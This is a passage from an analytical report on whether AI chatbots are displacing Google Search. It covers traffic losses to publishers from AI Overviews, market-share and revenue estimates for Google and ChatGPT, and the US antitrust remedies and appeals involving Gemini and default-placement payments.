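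Much of the gain also disappeared after Google released AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. By the end of that year, the estimated increase had shrunk from 17.2 comments a day to 4.6 in experience-based communities, and from 7.7 to 4.8 in factual ones. People who can ask Google a follow-up question have less need to ask it on a forum. Sites that now benefit from short summaries could lose that gain as Google moves more people into conversations with its AI.

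### What Google gains and what publishers lose

Google's clearest gain from Overviews is that more people stay on its own pages, and so far it has lost little advertising as a result. Removing Overviews did not detectably change the number of clicks on advertisements, though there were so few of these clicks that the experiment could have missed a modest change. Google also produces fewer summaries where it earns most. Grossman and colleagues received one for 95% of complex questions that people had asked on Reddit, but for only 17% of queries that shoppers had typed into Amazon. In Agarwal and Sen's data, searches without an Overview produced more than twice as many advertising clicks as searches with one. Google has thus been answering mainly the questions that bring in little money, which is the low-risk strategy in the earlier example of 800 informational and 200 commercial questions.

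It is harder to tell whether Overviews stop people from leaving for ChatGPT. People who lost their Overviews for two weeks did not search Google noticeably less and were no less satisfied, so there is no sign that the summaries were keeping them on Google. But most of them didn't know anything was missing, whereas if Google had never introduced written answers, its users would have had years to hear from friends that ChatGPT offered such answers.

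Suppose a website receives 100,000 visits a month from Google and earns $20 from advertising per 1,000 visits, for a total of $2,000. If its visitors come from a typical mix of searches, losing 16% of those visits would reduce its revenue to $1,680. If it specialises in factual questions and every search that leads to it now produces an Overview, losing 38% would reduce its revenue to $1,240, while its writers' pay would stay the same. ChatGPT is unlikely to make up the difference, since only about 5% of its recorded sessions led to an outside visit.

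Publishers have few ways to respond to AI Overviews. Google lets websites block its AI crawler, but Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews could still draw on the content of sites that did so, though they cited those sites less often. A publisher that blocks the crawler may therefore lose the few clicks that citations bring and still compete with a summary at the top of the page. Overviews also cited Google's own websites more often than the ordinary results linked to them.

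If enough publishers cut back or close, Google will have less new material to summarise. Each site contributes only a small amount, so Google has little reason to worry about losing any one of them. A two-week experiment can't measure what happens when many sites stop publishing.

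## Market shares, advertising revenue and distribution

The browser experiment on AI Overviews left out people who had already moved to ChatGPT. Market figures include them, and the most recent figures are from November 2026, more than a year after the browsing records end. But the companies that publish these figures, most of which have something to sell, count different things.

### What the 90% leaves out

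Google had about 90% of the world's web searches before ChatGPT launched, and its share was about the same more than two years later, according to Marketplace (2025). *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026) gave the same share in June 2026.

Search market share figures compare search engines only with each other. Suppose Google handles 90 of every 100 searches, and chatbots then take half the searches from every search engine. Google now handles 45 out of 50, which is still 90%. Its share falls only if it loses a larger fraction of its searches than Bing and the others do. A steady 90% share is therefore good evidence that Google is holding off other search engines, but it does not measure how many searches Google has lost to chatbots.

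Web-analytics companies such as StatCounter measure market share with code that website owners install to record which search engine each visitor came from. A search that ends without a click isn't counted, so AI Overviews should lower Google's measured share slightly even if people search as much as before. If Google sends 90 of every 100 visits and loses 16% of them, as the browser experiment would imply, while other engines still send 10, its share falls to 75.6 out of 85.6, or 88%.

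The browsing-data company Datos tracks the use of both search engines and chatbots. It found that 5.99% of searches in desktop browsers went to chatbots in July 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to the BBC's *AI challenges the dominance of Google search*. If Google had 90% of the rest, its share of all these searches was about 85%. The Datos figure excludes phones and chatbots' own apps, where much chatbot use takes place.

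### OpenAI's one-fifth

On 2 November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told journalists in New York that ChatGPT handled roughly one-fifth as many searches as Google. Ehsan points out in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* (2026) that Fry gave no number for Google, no period and no region. The Verge's account, which 凤凰网 relays in Chinese in *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), also does not give the source of the Google figure.

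Fry described a search in two ways that don't quite match. Ehsan quotes a broad definition, which covers anything people would once have asked a search engine. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a narrower one, which counts a question if ChatGPT searches the web for it. Someone who wants to know what "osmosis" means would once have used Google, but ChatGPT can answer from its training, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI leaves out such definitions, along with simple instructions. Leaving them out makes the count too low as a measure of what Google has lost. On the other hand, ChatGPT searches the web for many prompts when users didn't ask it to, and some of those people would never have gone to Google.

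A rough check suggests that OpenAI's estimate of one-fifth is on the high side. Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings, put Google at about 13.7 billion searches a day. A fifth of that is 2.7 billion, more than the roughly 2.5 billion messages people sent ChatGPT each day in July 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users have grown by about half since late 2025, from 800 million to 1.2 billion. If messages grew at the same rate, ChatGPT now receives about 3.75 billion a day, and more than 70% of them would have to trigger a web search to reach 2.7 billion. In the 2025 logs, only about a quarter of messages were requests for information, or a little over half if practical guidance is included. OpenAI could still be right if each person now sends many more messages, or if it used a lower estimate for Google.

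Outside estimates are lower. In February 2026 Ahrefs estimated that ChatGPT handled about 12% as many traditional search queries as Google. seoClarity, which sells similar software, put the figure at 7.5%. ChatGPT's searches would have had to grow by two-thirds relative to Google's to rise from 12% to 20% by November, which is fast but possible.

Even the lowest of these estimates would make ChatGPT a bigger competitor than Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2023 that Bing had about 3% of the search market, and the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed Fry, put it at 5%. If other search engines handle 11 searches for every 100 on Google, a 5% market share is about 5.5 searches for every 100 Google searches. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT is 7.5 on seoClarity's estimate and 20 on OpenAI's.

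### A smaller share of a larger total

Google's share of all these searches follows from simple addition. With Google at 100, other search engines at 11 and ChatGPT at 20:

Google's share = 100 ÷ (100 + 11 + 20) = 76%

The same sum with the other estimates gives:

| Estimate used for ChatGPT | ChatGPT searches per 100 on Google | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT left out | 0 | 90% |
| seoClarity | 7.5 | 84% |
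| Ahrefs | 12 | 81% |
| OpenAI | 20 | 76% |

Including Gemini in Google's total would raise these shares, and including Copilot, Claude and other chatbots among its competitors would lower them. The calculation also counts a ChatGPT question and a Google query equally, though one long question may replace several short queries.

Google can lose share while its search volume grows. If ChatGPT doubled to 40 and other engines stayed at 11, Google would need 65% more searches to keep its 76% share.

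In February 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that traditional search engine volume would drop 25% by 2026. Kantrowitz (2024), in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?*, called the forecast aggressive. The forecast now looks badly wrong about volume. In October 2026 Sundar Pichai said that Google's queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, and Google handles so much of the total that volume would not have fallen 25% even if every other engine had disappeared. Gartner's one possible defence is that its forecast covered only traditional searches, while Google's total includes AI Mode.

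### Search revenue through 2025 and 2026

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports advertising revenue every quarter under the heading "Google Search & other", which also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store. The figures below come from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) and *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and, for later results, from PPC Land and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The first two figures for 2025 are calculated from the growth rates.

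| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $51 billion | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| April to June | about $54 billion | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| July to September | $56.57 billion | $63.35 billion | 12% |
| October to December | $63.1 billion | not yet reported | |

For most of this time, there was no evidence in the figures that chatbots were hurting Google's business. Growth was speeding up in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, but it slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was almost the same as in the previous quarter, whereas it had risen 4% to 5% between the same two quarters of 2025.

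The earlier slowdown in growth, from 19% to 17%, may have had little to do with search. Exchange rates added about three percentage points to Alphabet's total growth in the first quarter and about one in the second. If Search benefited as much as the rest of the company, its underlying growth was about 16% in both quarters. To explain the later drop to 12%, the effect of exchange rates would have had to change by several points. Some slowdown was also likely because growth was now measured against a stronger period in 2025.

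Google named AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason for the slowdown in search growth, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026). Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that "monetization in AI Mode is lower" than in ordinary search.

Clicks on advertisements rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, according to Alphabet's formal filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That implies growth of 12% to 13% in the first half. The average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. Together, the third-quarter increases in clicks and price account for all the growth in revenue, since 1.08 × 1.04 is about 1.12. Because prices rose at a steady rate, the slowdown came from slower growth in clicks.

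It came while the number of queries was growing faster. Google doesn't say how much faster, so outsiders can't calculate advertising clicks per query, but the trend in that ratio must have worsened. If AI Mode is the reason, Google is keeping the queries but earning less from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query in AI Mode earns 60 cents for every dollar it would earn in ordinary search. If a fifth of all queries move there, average revenue per query falls by 8%, and Google needs almost 9% more queries to earn the same revenue.

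The same trend would appear if shoppers were leaving for ChatGPT while other people asked Google more questions that attract no advertising. Google has an interest in preferring the first explanation, because it can hope to solve that problem by adding advertisements to AI Mode.

### The fall in the shares

Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13%, from $324.89 on 28 October 2026, just before the company published these results, to $283.82 the next day. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) puts the loss in market value at $482 billion. OpenAI's claim came five days after the results, so it can't have caused the drop.

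Slower growth in Search was one of several disappointments. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the investor David Wagner, who said investors needed Search to speed up because the market was worried about AI eating into Google's main business. Alphabet's total revenue also fell slightly short of forecasts. Capital spending of $51.4 billion in three months left the company with a negative cash flow of $9.1 billion, and it told investors to expect significantly higher spending in 2027. Net income fell 24%, though Xinhua attributes most of the drop to losses on Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies, which are unrelated to search.

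Another reason share prices are a poor measure of displacement is that they reflect guesses about profits many years away, which can change on very little news. Stan reports that Alphabet lost roughly 7% of its value in June 2026 after two prominent AI researchers left for competitors, although neither departure reduced Google's search traffic.

### Advertising and shopping in ChatGPT

Google could lose many informational queries with little loss of revenue, so the slowdown matters most if shoppers are behind it. In 2025 the District Court found that commercial queries had not yet moved to chatbots. OpenAI did not sell advertisements in ChatGPT then, but it has since started, and Fry said the business reached annualized revenue of more than $1 billion within 200 days. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that advertisements would show pictures of products. Previously they had shown only a company's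 name, its logo and a product link. Fry also said that most users didn't seem to mind the advertisements, though outsiders can't easily check this.

One billion dollars a year in ChatGPT advertising is about $250 million a quarter, or 0.4% of Google's Search revenue in the third quarter. That is too little to explain Google's slowdown. If Search revenue had grown by 17% again, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher. Even if all of the ChatGPT spending would otherwise have gone to Google, it would have accounted for only about a tenth of that gap.

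These numbers also allow a rough estimate of advertising revenue per search. If ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google and earns 0.4% as much advertising revenue, it makes about 2 cents per search for every dollar Google makes per search. With seoClarity's lower estimate of ChatGPT's volume, it makes about 5 cents. Either people still take most of their shopping questions to Google, or they ask ChatGPT and OpenAI hasn't yet found a way to make money from many of them. In the second case, Google could be losing valuable queries that don't yet show up in anyone's advertising revenue.

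Google's reports give more support to the first explanation, at least until the spring. Retail contributed most to Search revenue growth at the end of 2025, and retail and financial services led it in early 2026. If shoppers had been leaving in large numbers, retailers should have been among the first to spend less. Google also told the BBC in 2025 that its commercial queries were still growing.

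There are some signs that people are taking commercially valuable searches to chatbots. Fry said people increasingly use ChatGPT's web search for subjects including health and finance, and finance is one of the areas that drove Google's growth. The BBC spoke to a marketing strategist who asks ChatGPT for skincare recommendations and used it to plan two weeks in Japan. Skincare and travel both attract plenty of advertisers. An executive at the marketing agency Digitas told the BBC that visitors who arrive from chatbots often seem more likely to buy. That could be because the chatbot has already helped them choose, in which case the search that led to the purchase took place outside Google.

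This evidence does not include a count of commercial queries. Advertising revenue depends on how many advertisements a company shows as well as on what people ask, and OpenAI has only just started showing them. The evidence suggests that some shopping research has moved to chatbots, but that most of the advertising spending had not followed by the autumn of 2026.

### AI Mode and Gemini

Google responded late to AI chatbots, partly by choice. *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026) reports that Fox, a Google executive, was surprised that people took to ChatGPT in 2022 even though it was slow and inaccurate. He still doesn't think Google should have released its own products sooner. His account attributes the delay to concerns about quality, whereas Arrow's replacement effect would attribute it to the profits Google stood to lose. These motives are hard to distinguish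 from outside the company.

Once Google responded, its AI products quickly reached a very large number of people. AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025, and AI Mode passed one billion within a year of its full release in the United States. The Gemini app grew from 750 million monthly users in the results Alphabet published in February 2026 to 950 million in July and one billion in October. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, so this growth isn't just people who tried it once.

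The user numbers for AI Mode are harder to interpret, because a monthly user may have opened it only once, and Google has made it easy to enter AI Mode from an AI Overview. Alphabet's figures for late 2025 are better evidence of a change in habits. American users were making twice as many AI Mode queries a day as they had at its launch, and these queries were three times as long as traditional ones. Many also led to a follow-up question.

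ChatGPT has also kept growing, with 1.2 billion weekly users in autumn 2026. That is more impressive than a billion monthly users because people have to come back more often to be counted. Yet *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reports that, by one measure, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026, while Gemini's rose. Like Google in search, OpenAI is now a market leader that is growing while its share shrinks.

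Gemini's gains after a late start are some evidence against a strong data loop in chatbots. But Google had ways to reach people that a start-up would lack, so its gains may owe as much to distribution as to quality.

### From Safari to assistants

Investors took notice of chatbots in May 2025, when Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% that day. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple's devices.

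Safari is only one way to search on an iPhone, and Google's total searches could grow even if its searches on Apple devices fell. If Safari hypothetically accounted for 30% of Google's searches and fell by 3% while all other searches grew by 4%, the total would still rise by about 2%. Alphabet reported double-digit growth in Search revenue for the quarter in which Cue testified, so investors who sold on the news did so, at the very least, before any decline appeared in that revenue.

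Cue's testimony is still useful because Apple can see what happens in its own browser. But Apple earned money from Google's default contract, which the court was considering banning. Evidence that Google already faced new competition strengthened the case for allowing such contracts. Apple also published no figures that would let anyone separate the effect of chatbots from that of other apps.

Since then, much of the competition for placement has moved from search boxes to assistants. In its results for late 2025, Alphabet announced several arrangements:

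- Apple is developing its next generation of AI models on the basis of Google's Gemini technology, and has made Google its preferred cloud provider.
- Samsung and other manufacturers are bringing Gemini to more kinds of device, which adds to the agreement that already puts it behind the side button on Samsung's phones.
- Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile network, is offering more than 500 million people an 18-month free trial of Gemini.
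- Google has built an assistant into Chrome that can browse websites for the user.

The Apple arrangement is very different from the old Safari contract. Someone who searches in Safari arrives on Google's results page and may click on an advertisement. Under the new arrangement, as Alphabet describes it, Google supplies technology for Apple's own models. Someone who asks an Apple assistant about hotels may get an answer that depends on Gemini without seeing a page where Google sells advertising. Google would be better off than if Apple had chosen OpenAI's technology, but it could still lose the search to Apple's assistant.

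The Jio offer is closer to the old method, since it puts Google's product in front of a huge number of people who did not ask for it. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests why this might work. A third of the people paid to use Bing for two weeks kept it when they had to choose again, and the Jio offer gives people a much longer trial of 18 months. The offer also makes user counts a weaker sign of preference, at least until the free period ends.

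OpenAI has fewer placements of this kind. In late 2024 it offered a browser add-on that sends searches to ChatGPT, but users had to install it. Marketplace interviewed someone who had made ChatGPT the default and used it for most searches, but described such people as exceptions. ChatGPT reached more than a billion users mostly without such placements, but defaults could matter more as chatbots become alike, because people would have less reason to look for a different one.

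There is no sign in Google's spending that phone makers and browser developers have used competition from chatbots to bargain for much higher payments. Alphabet's traffic acquisition costs, which include its payments for default placements, rose 12% in late 2025 and 11% in early 2026, more slowly than Search revenue. These costs also include payments to websites that carry Google's advertisements. That part of the business is shrinking, so payments for defaults may have grown faster than the total. Courts have limited what contracts for default placements can require.

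### Displaced or absorbed

Both popular accounts of these figures omit something important. Stan argues that Google is winning on the measures investors watch now but losing ground on those that will matter in five years. The strongest support for this is the fall from 90% to about 76% calculated above, which means that much of the growth in searching has gone to a company that barely took part in it three years earlier. Household records also suggest that regular chatbot users give up some Google searches.

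If chatbots displace Google Search as the theories describe, people should eventually search less on Google and advertisers should move elsewhere. So far, Google's queries are at a record high, and in a quarter that investors considered bad, its Search revenue was almost $6.8 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase is roughly 27 times what ChatGPT earns from advertising in a quarter. OpenAI has so far gained a much larger share of queries than of advertising revenue.

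*Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026) argues the opposite, that Google absorbed the threat by building AI Mode into its main product, running it on cheaper models than its competitors use, and keeping the same business model. The cost part of the argument holds up well. Google said in April 2026 that it had cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since moving to a newer model, and its consumer business kept 45% of its revenue as operating profit in the first quarter. Google can clearly afford to answer its users' questions with AI.

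Battelle wrote in mid-September that the business model was clearly working, citing Alphabet's earnings, but six weeks later Google said that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search. Earnings were weak evidence anyway, because Alphabet's profits rise and fall with the value of its shareholdings. These and similar items added $37.7 billion in the first quarter, while losses on shareholdings subtracted $8.7 billion in the third. Battelle also credits the May 2026 redesign with bringing in a billion users almost overnight, but Google announced that figure together with the redesign, when AI Mode had already been available to Americans for a year.

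Google appears to be absorbing the challenge from chatbots at a lower profit, an explanation that fits the 2026 figures better than either of the other accounts. People are asking Google more questions, a growing share of them in AI Mode, but each query brings in fewer advertising clicks than it would have if earlier trends had continued. Ehsan (2026), in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*, sees growing pressure on the business that funds the rest of Alphabet. Google has not absorbed the challenge completely, because ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users during the same period.

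Google's next step is to put more advertisements into AI Mode. By early 2026 it was testing them below the answers, along with special offers for people who seemed ready to buy and a format that shows which shops sell the products an answer recommends. Shortly after the third-quarter results, a single post saying that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google's page set off talk of a retreat, though Google was still expanding advertising in AI Mode at the time, as Rijo notes. If advertising clicks catch up with queries as these formats spread, the slowdown was a temporary effect of the change of format. If they don't, either people don't want advertisements in a conversation or those who were ready to buy have gone elsewhere.

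## How courts and regulators have treated the chatbot threat

Google's success in absorbing chatbots depends partly on what it is legally allowed to do. In the United States, Judge Mehta had to decide this in 2025, when he chose remedies for Google's illegal search monopoly. The contracts he had ruled against in 2024 concerned ordinary search, but by the remedies hearing he thought the case was as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about competition between search engines.

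The judge had reasons to be both milder and stricter with Google because of chatbots. If ChatGPT was already competing with Google, there was less need to restrain Google. But if Google could use its position in search to win the chatbot market too, he had to restrain it there as well.

### Findings on chatbots and search

In September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that chatbots might be having some effect on the use of search engines but had not removed the need for them. Cue's testimony about Safari was the main evidence of an effect. But Hsiao testified that Google tracks how many queries chatbots take from Google Search, and that the Gemini app was not taking a significant number. The plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that AI was not yet a replacement for search.

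Hsiao's point about Gemini is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which was far more popular. Google estimated that in late March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million. OpenAI put its own share of the US chatbot market at about 85% in December 2024, with Gemini at 7%. Google was therefore a minor competitor in chatbots, despite its dominance in search.

The court also found that people did not yet commonly use chatbots for navigational or commercial queries. To recommend running shoes, a chatbot needs data on which ones are on sale and at what price, so Hsiao expected it to need either a search index or access to retailers' databases. Cue did not think any existing search engine could seriously challenge Google for the default position in Safari, but he thought OpenAI or Perplexity might. Apple was considering an AI product as a search option in Safari and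 expected to add one within a year.

These findings describe the spring of 2025. ChatGPT has since grown a great deal and started showing advertisements, so a judge hearing the evidence today might well find a larger effect.

### What Mehta ordered and refused

The plaintiffs wanted a long list of measures, to last up to ten years. Google proposed a ban on exclusive contracts, to last three. Mehta chose a term of six years and accepted only part of the plaintiffs' list:

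| Proposed measure | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Ordered, for Gemini as well as Search | Google had broken the law with such contracts |
| Sale of Chrome | Refused | Too weak a link between the violation and Google's dominance |
| Ban on payments for placement | Refused for now | Risk of harm to phone makers, browser developers and users |
| Sharing of index and user-interaction data | Ordered in a narrower form | The contracts had increased Google's lead in data |
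| Sharing of advertising data | Refused | Too little evidence that it would help competition |
| Supply of search results and text ads to competitors | Ordered, mostly on ordinary commercial terms | Competitors need them while they build their own systems |
| Choice screens | Refused | No proof that they help, and courts should avoid designing products |
| More control for publishers over Google's use of their pages | Refused | No connection with the violation |

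The plaintiffs argued that Google should sell Chrome because it is the most popular browser and its default setting brings Google 20% of US queries. Tasneem Chipty, an economist who testified for them, estimated that a sale would move 7% of the market to Google's competitors. Mehta replied that the plaintiffs objected only to Chrome's default search engine, not to Google's ownership of the browser. The case also concerned only the American market, and more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States.

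He also doubted that Chrome would work as well under a new owner, because it relies on Google's systems for signing in, storing data, blocking dangerous websites and installing updates. None of these reasons involves chatbots.

### Why Google can still pay for defaults

Chatbots mattered much more to the decision on payments. The plaintiffs wanted to stop Google from paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers for almost any placement. Chipty estimated that such a ban could move 31% of queries to competitors. It might also lead Apple to build its own search engine, since Cue did not dispute that Google's payments discouraged Apple from doing so.

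Mehta called the reasons for a ban sound but worried about what Google's partners would do. If they kept Google as the default because it was the best search engine, Google would get the same searches and save tens of billions of dollars a year. It paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022. If the partners switched, they would probably earn less, because some users would go back to Google and other bidders would no longer have to compete with it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared it could go out of business. Samsung said it might have to raise phone prices or remove features.

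Mehta relied partly on the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, whose model predicted a large loss to users if Bing became the default everywhere. Yet he dismissed Chipty's 31% figure as too speculative, partly because she had assumed that Google's partners would switch to another search engine. The model rested on much the same assumption, and it also predicted a very large gain for Bing. Users would lose only if the partners switched, which would also help competitors a great deal. Mehta had reason to fear both that partners would keep Google and that they would switch, but a browser developer that kept Google could not also push its users onto a worse search engine.

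Chatbots made Mehta more comfortable allowing the payments. At the first trial, Nadella had called internet search the "biggest no fly zone" for Silicon Valley investors. By 2025, investors and large technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid AI companies that made better products. He said he would reconsider banning the payments if competition did not recover.

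### The final terms

The two sides could not agree on the wording of the judgment. In a second opinion, dated 5 December 2025, the District Court settled their disputes and entered the final judgment.

Several of the disputes were about Gemini. Google accepted that it could not require phone makers to install Search to get Google Maps, but its draft would have allowed it to offer Maps only to companies that also installed Gemini. Google argued that it had no market power in chatbots and that Microsoft tied its own chatbot to other products. Mehta had seen no evidence that Microsoft did so, and said the purpose was to let others compete, not to give Google equal treatment. He applied the same restrictions to Gemini as to Search.

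The judge also closed a gap in the ban on tying products together. Google's draft covered only agreements that made licensing one product conditional on taking another. That wording might have let Google refuse to license its Play app store to a phone maker that would not install Search, because a refusal involves no agreement. The final judgment forbids Google from imposing such a condition, whether or not it appears in an agreement.

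Google's contracts for default placement now have to end after a year. Google had wanted longer contracts that its partners could leave each year without a fee. The plaintiffs feared that Google would discourage partners from leaving, for example by raising its payments every year. The one-year limit gives companies such as OpenAI a regular chance to make an offer, although they may still have to bid against Google.

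AI companies can qualify for the data and search results, but not automatically. A company must:

- meet security standards and agree to regular security and privacy audits
- pose no risk to US national security
- show that it plans to invest and compete in, or with, the markets for search or search advertising.

The words "or with" matter because ChatGPT does much more than search. Mehta added them in September so that the definition would include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. An AI product counts only if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide range of subjects from public information, so a tool that only edits photographs would not count.

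The plaintiffs decide who qualifies, with advice from a committee of technical experts. Companies must requalify every year, because Google feared that some would collect its data and then abandon their plans to compete. Mehta thought requalifying would be easy for Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI, which he named as companies that already compete or intend to.

The data could help a chatbot most with obscure pages. The plaintiffs had asked for a list of the web pages in Google's index, with each page's address and details such as when Google last crawled it, and Mehta granted part of this request. A company that knows a page exists can crawl it itself, which addresses the hardest part of building an index. The user-interaction data should help it learn which pages people find useful for rare queries.

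Google must also supply search results and text advertisements to qualified competitors while they develop their own. DuckDuckGo uses Bing's results in a similar way. A chatbot developer could ground its answers in Google's results, which Google had previously refused to provide to OpenAI.

### Whether new competition makes remedies unnecessary

Google's best argument is that chatbot companies have succeeded without help. By 2025 no company's models had a lasting lead in quality, and OpenAI had partnerships with Apple, T-Mobile and Yahoo, among others. ChatGPT gained most of its users without default placements, so a product that was different enough could evidently reach people despite Google's old contracts.

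Forced sharing also has drawbacks. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, said that Google would have less reason to improve its search engine if competitors shared the benefits, and that competitors would have less reason to improve theirs if they could use Google's data. He also argued that companies arrive at different products by each doing the same work, even if the duplication looks wasteful. If chatbots are going to end Google's dominance anyway, forced sharing would do this harm without benefiting the public. In a leading antitrust treatise that Mehta cited, Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp accept that aggressive remedies are unnecessary when new technology makes the old system obsolete.

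Mehta answered that AI had not yet done this. Microsoft had added AI to Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap on desktop, but no new partner had made Bing its default, and as far as he knew Bing had gained no market share. Neeva had built its search engine on AI and still shut down. These are good examples of how hard it is to win with a better search engine, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots, because ChatGPT won its users by offering something Bing and Neeva did not.

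The stronger argument for remedies is that Google could use its lead in search to gain one in chatbots. A chatbot needs a good index to answer rare questions, and Google has the best one. Google can also use its search profits to pay for Gemini's place on phones, as it already does with Samsung. If Mehta had left Gemini out of the remedies, Google could have signed exclusive contracts for it. The search case took almost five years to get from complaint to remedies, so a second case over those contracts might have ended only after most people had settled on a chatbot.

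Chipty also gave reasons to think that the harms Murphy described would be modest. Google would still have to improve its products as competitors got better, even if it had to share some of the benefits. Competitors would still have to offer something different, because few people would leave Google for a copy of it. Mehta agreed and added that Google could hardly cut its investment in search during a race to develop AI.

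Events since the ruling fit both arguments. ChatGPT has become a much larger competitor, as Google would expect. But Gemini has grown quickly too, and ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market has fallen. This is what the plaintiffs feared, although Gemini may have gained users simply because it improved.

With so much uncertainty, it makes sense to compare how much harm each remedy would do if it turned out to be unnecessary. One-year contracts would do little. Data sharing could weaken the incentive to invest, and a court could stop further releases but could not undo a competitor's past use of the data. A sale of Chrome would be very hard to reverse. Mehta mostly preferred the less harmful remedies. The main weakness of his decision is that it allows payments, which let Google use its search profits to compete for placement in the chatbot market. His only safeguard is a promise to revisit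 the issue.

### The appeals

Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to put the ruling on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports. The Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

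Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee’s Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed on 22 May, asks the appeals court to reverse the whole decision. Google argues that it won the default positions by offering a better product and more money, which is what competition should reward. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's summary of this point in October: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google already led the market by a wide margin in 2009, before any of the conduct in the case. An Apple executive testified that "no price" would have won Microsoft the default in Safari.

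Google also says its contracts with Apple and Mozilla were not exclusive, because both companies could and did promote other search engines. It argues that Mehta should have counted shopping, travel and other specialised sites as competitors, because they compete for the queries that earn money.

In the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the plaintiffs ask why Google paid so much for defaults if nobody else could have won them. They point out that Google made its first exclusive deal with Apple partly because it feared that Yahoo might replace it. They add that Apple's preference for Google proves little, because Google's contracts had kept competitors from getting the searches they needed to improve.

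On remedies, Google repeats its objection that Mehta never measured the effect of the illegal contracts, and criticises him for relying on his confidence that they had contributed significantly. Google describes two judges who are each 80% confident that a company broke the law to gain market share. One thinks the company gained 5% of the market and the other thinks it gained 45%. Google argues that the two judges should not order the same remedy, but that Mehta's method could lead them to.

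This criticism is fair, but nobody can observe how search would have developed over more than a decade without the contracts. The US Department of Justice notes that Google's own expert acknowledged nobody was going to present such an account. If courts required one, a company that broke the law for longer would be harder to correct.

Google's narrowest argument is that even if the data sharing stands, companies that offer AI products but neither have nor plan a search engine should not benefit. Chatbots like ChatGPT did not exist when the case began, and Mehta did not find that Google had harmed them. The plaintiffs reply that Google itself proposed to extend the ban on exclusive contracts to AI products, and has not explained why one remedy may cover them and another may not. They also cite the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which the courts extended a remedy to newer technologies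 that threatened the same monopoly.

OpenAI might qualify even if Google won this point, because it is building its own index and could say that it plans to build a search engine. A chatbot company that relied entirely on someone else's index would find that harder to argue.

The plaintiffs' own appeal is about the payments. They argue that a judge must first identify the remedies that would restore competition, and may consider harm to other companies only when choosing among those remedies. In their view, Mehta never decided whether competition could recover without a ban. He acknowledged that continued payments could weaken his other remedies, and the plaintiffs say his only answer to this problem was his hope about AI. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits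 of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

The plaintiffs want the appeals court to have Mehta consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling, ask for harsher remedies* (2026). If they succeed, he will have much more evidence about chatbots than he had in 2025. That evidence could support either side, because ChatGPT has attracted a huge number of users while Google has kept nearly all the advertising revenue.

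Both sides asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The final version of the plaintiffs' brief, dated 21 October 2026, was still marked "oral argument not yet scheduled". Even if the judges hear the case in December, they are unlikely to decide it before 2027.

It is unclear whether any competitor has received Google's data yet. Under Mehta's timetable, most of the judgment took effect in early February 2026, 60 days after he entered it, and a competitor then had to qualify before receiving any data. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reported in May that the judgment had already begun to change how Google operates, but the limits on contracts could explain that even if no data had been shared.

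### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest technology companies, requires Google to offer other search engines, on fair terms, anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. The EU does not first have to prove that Google broke the law.

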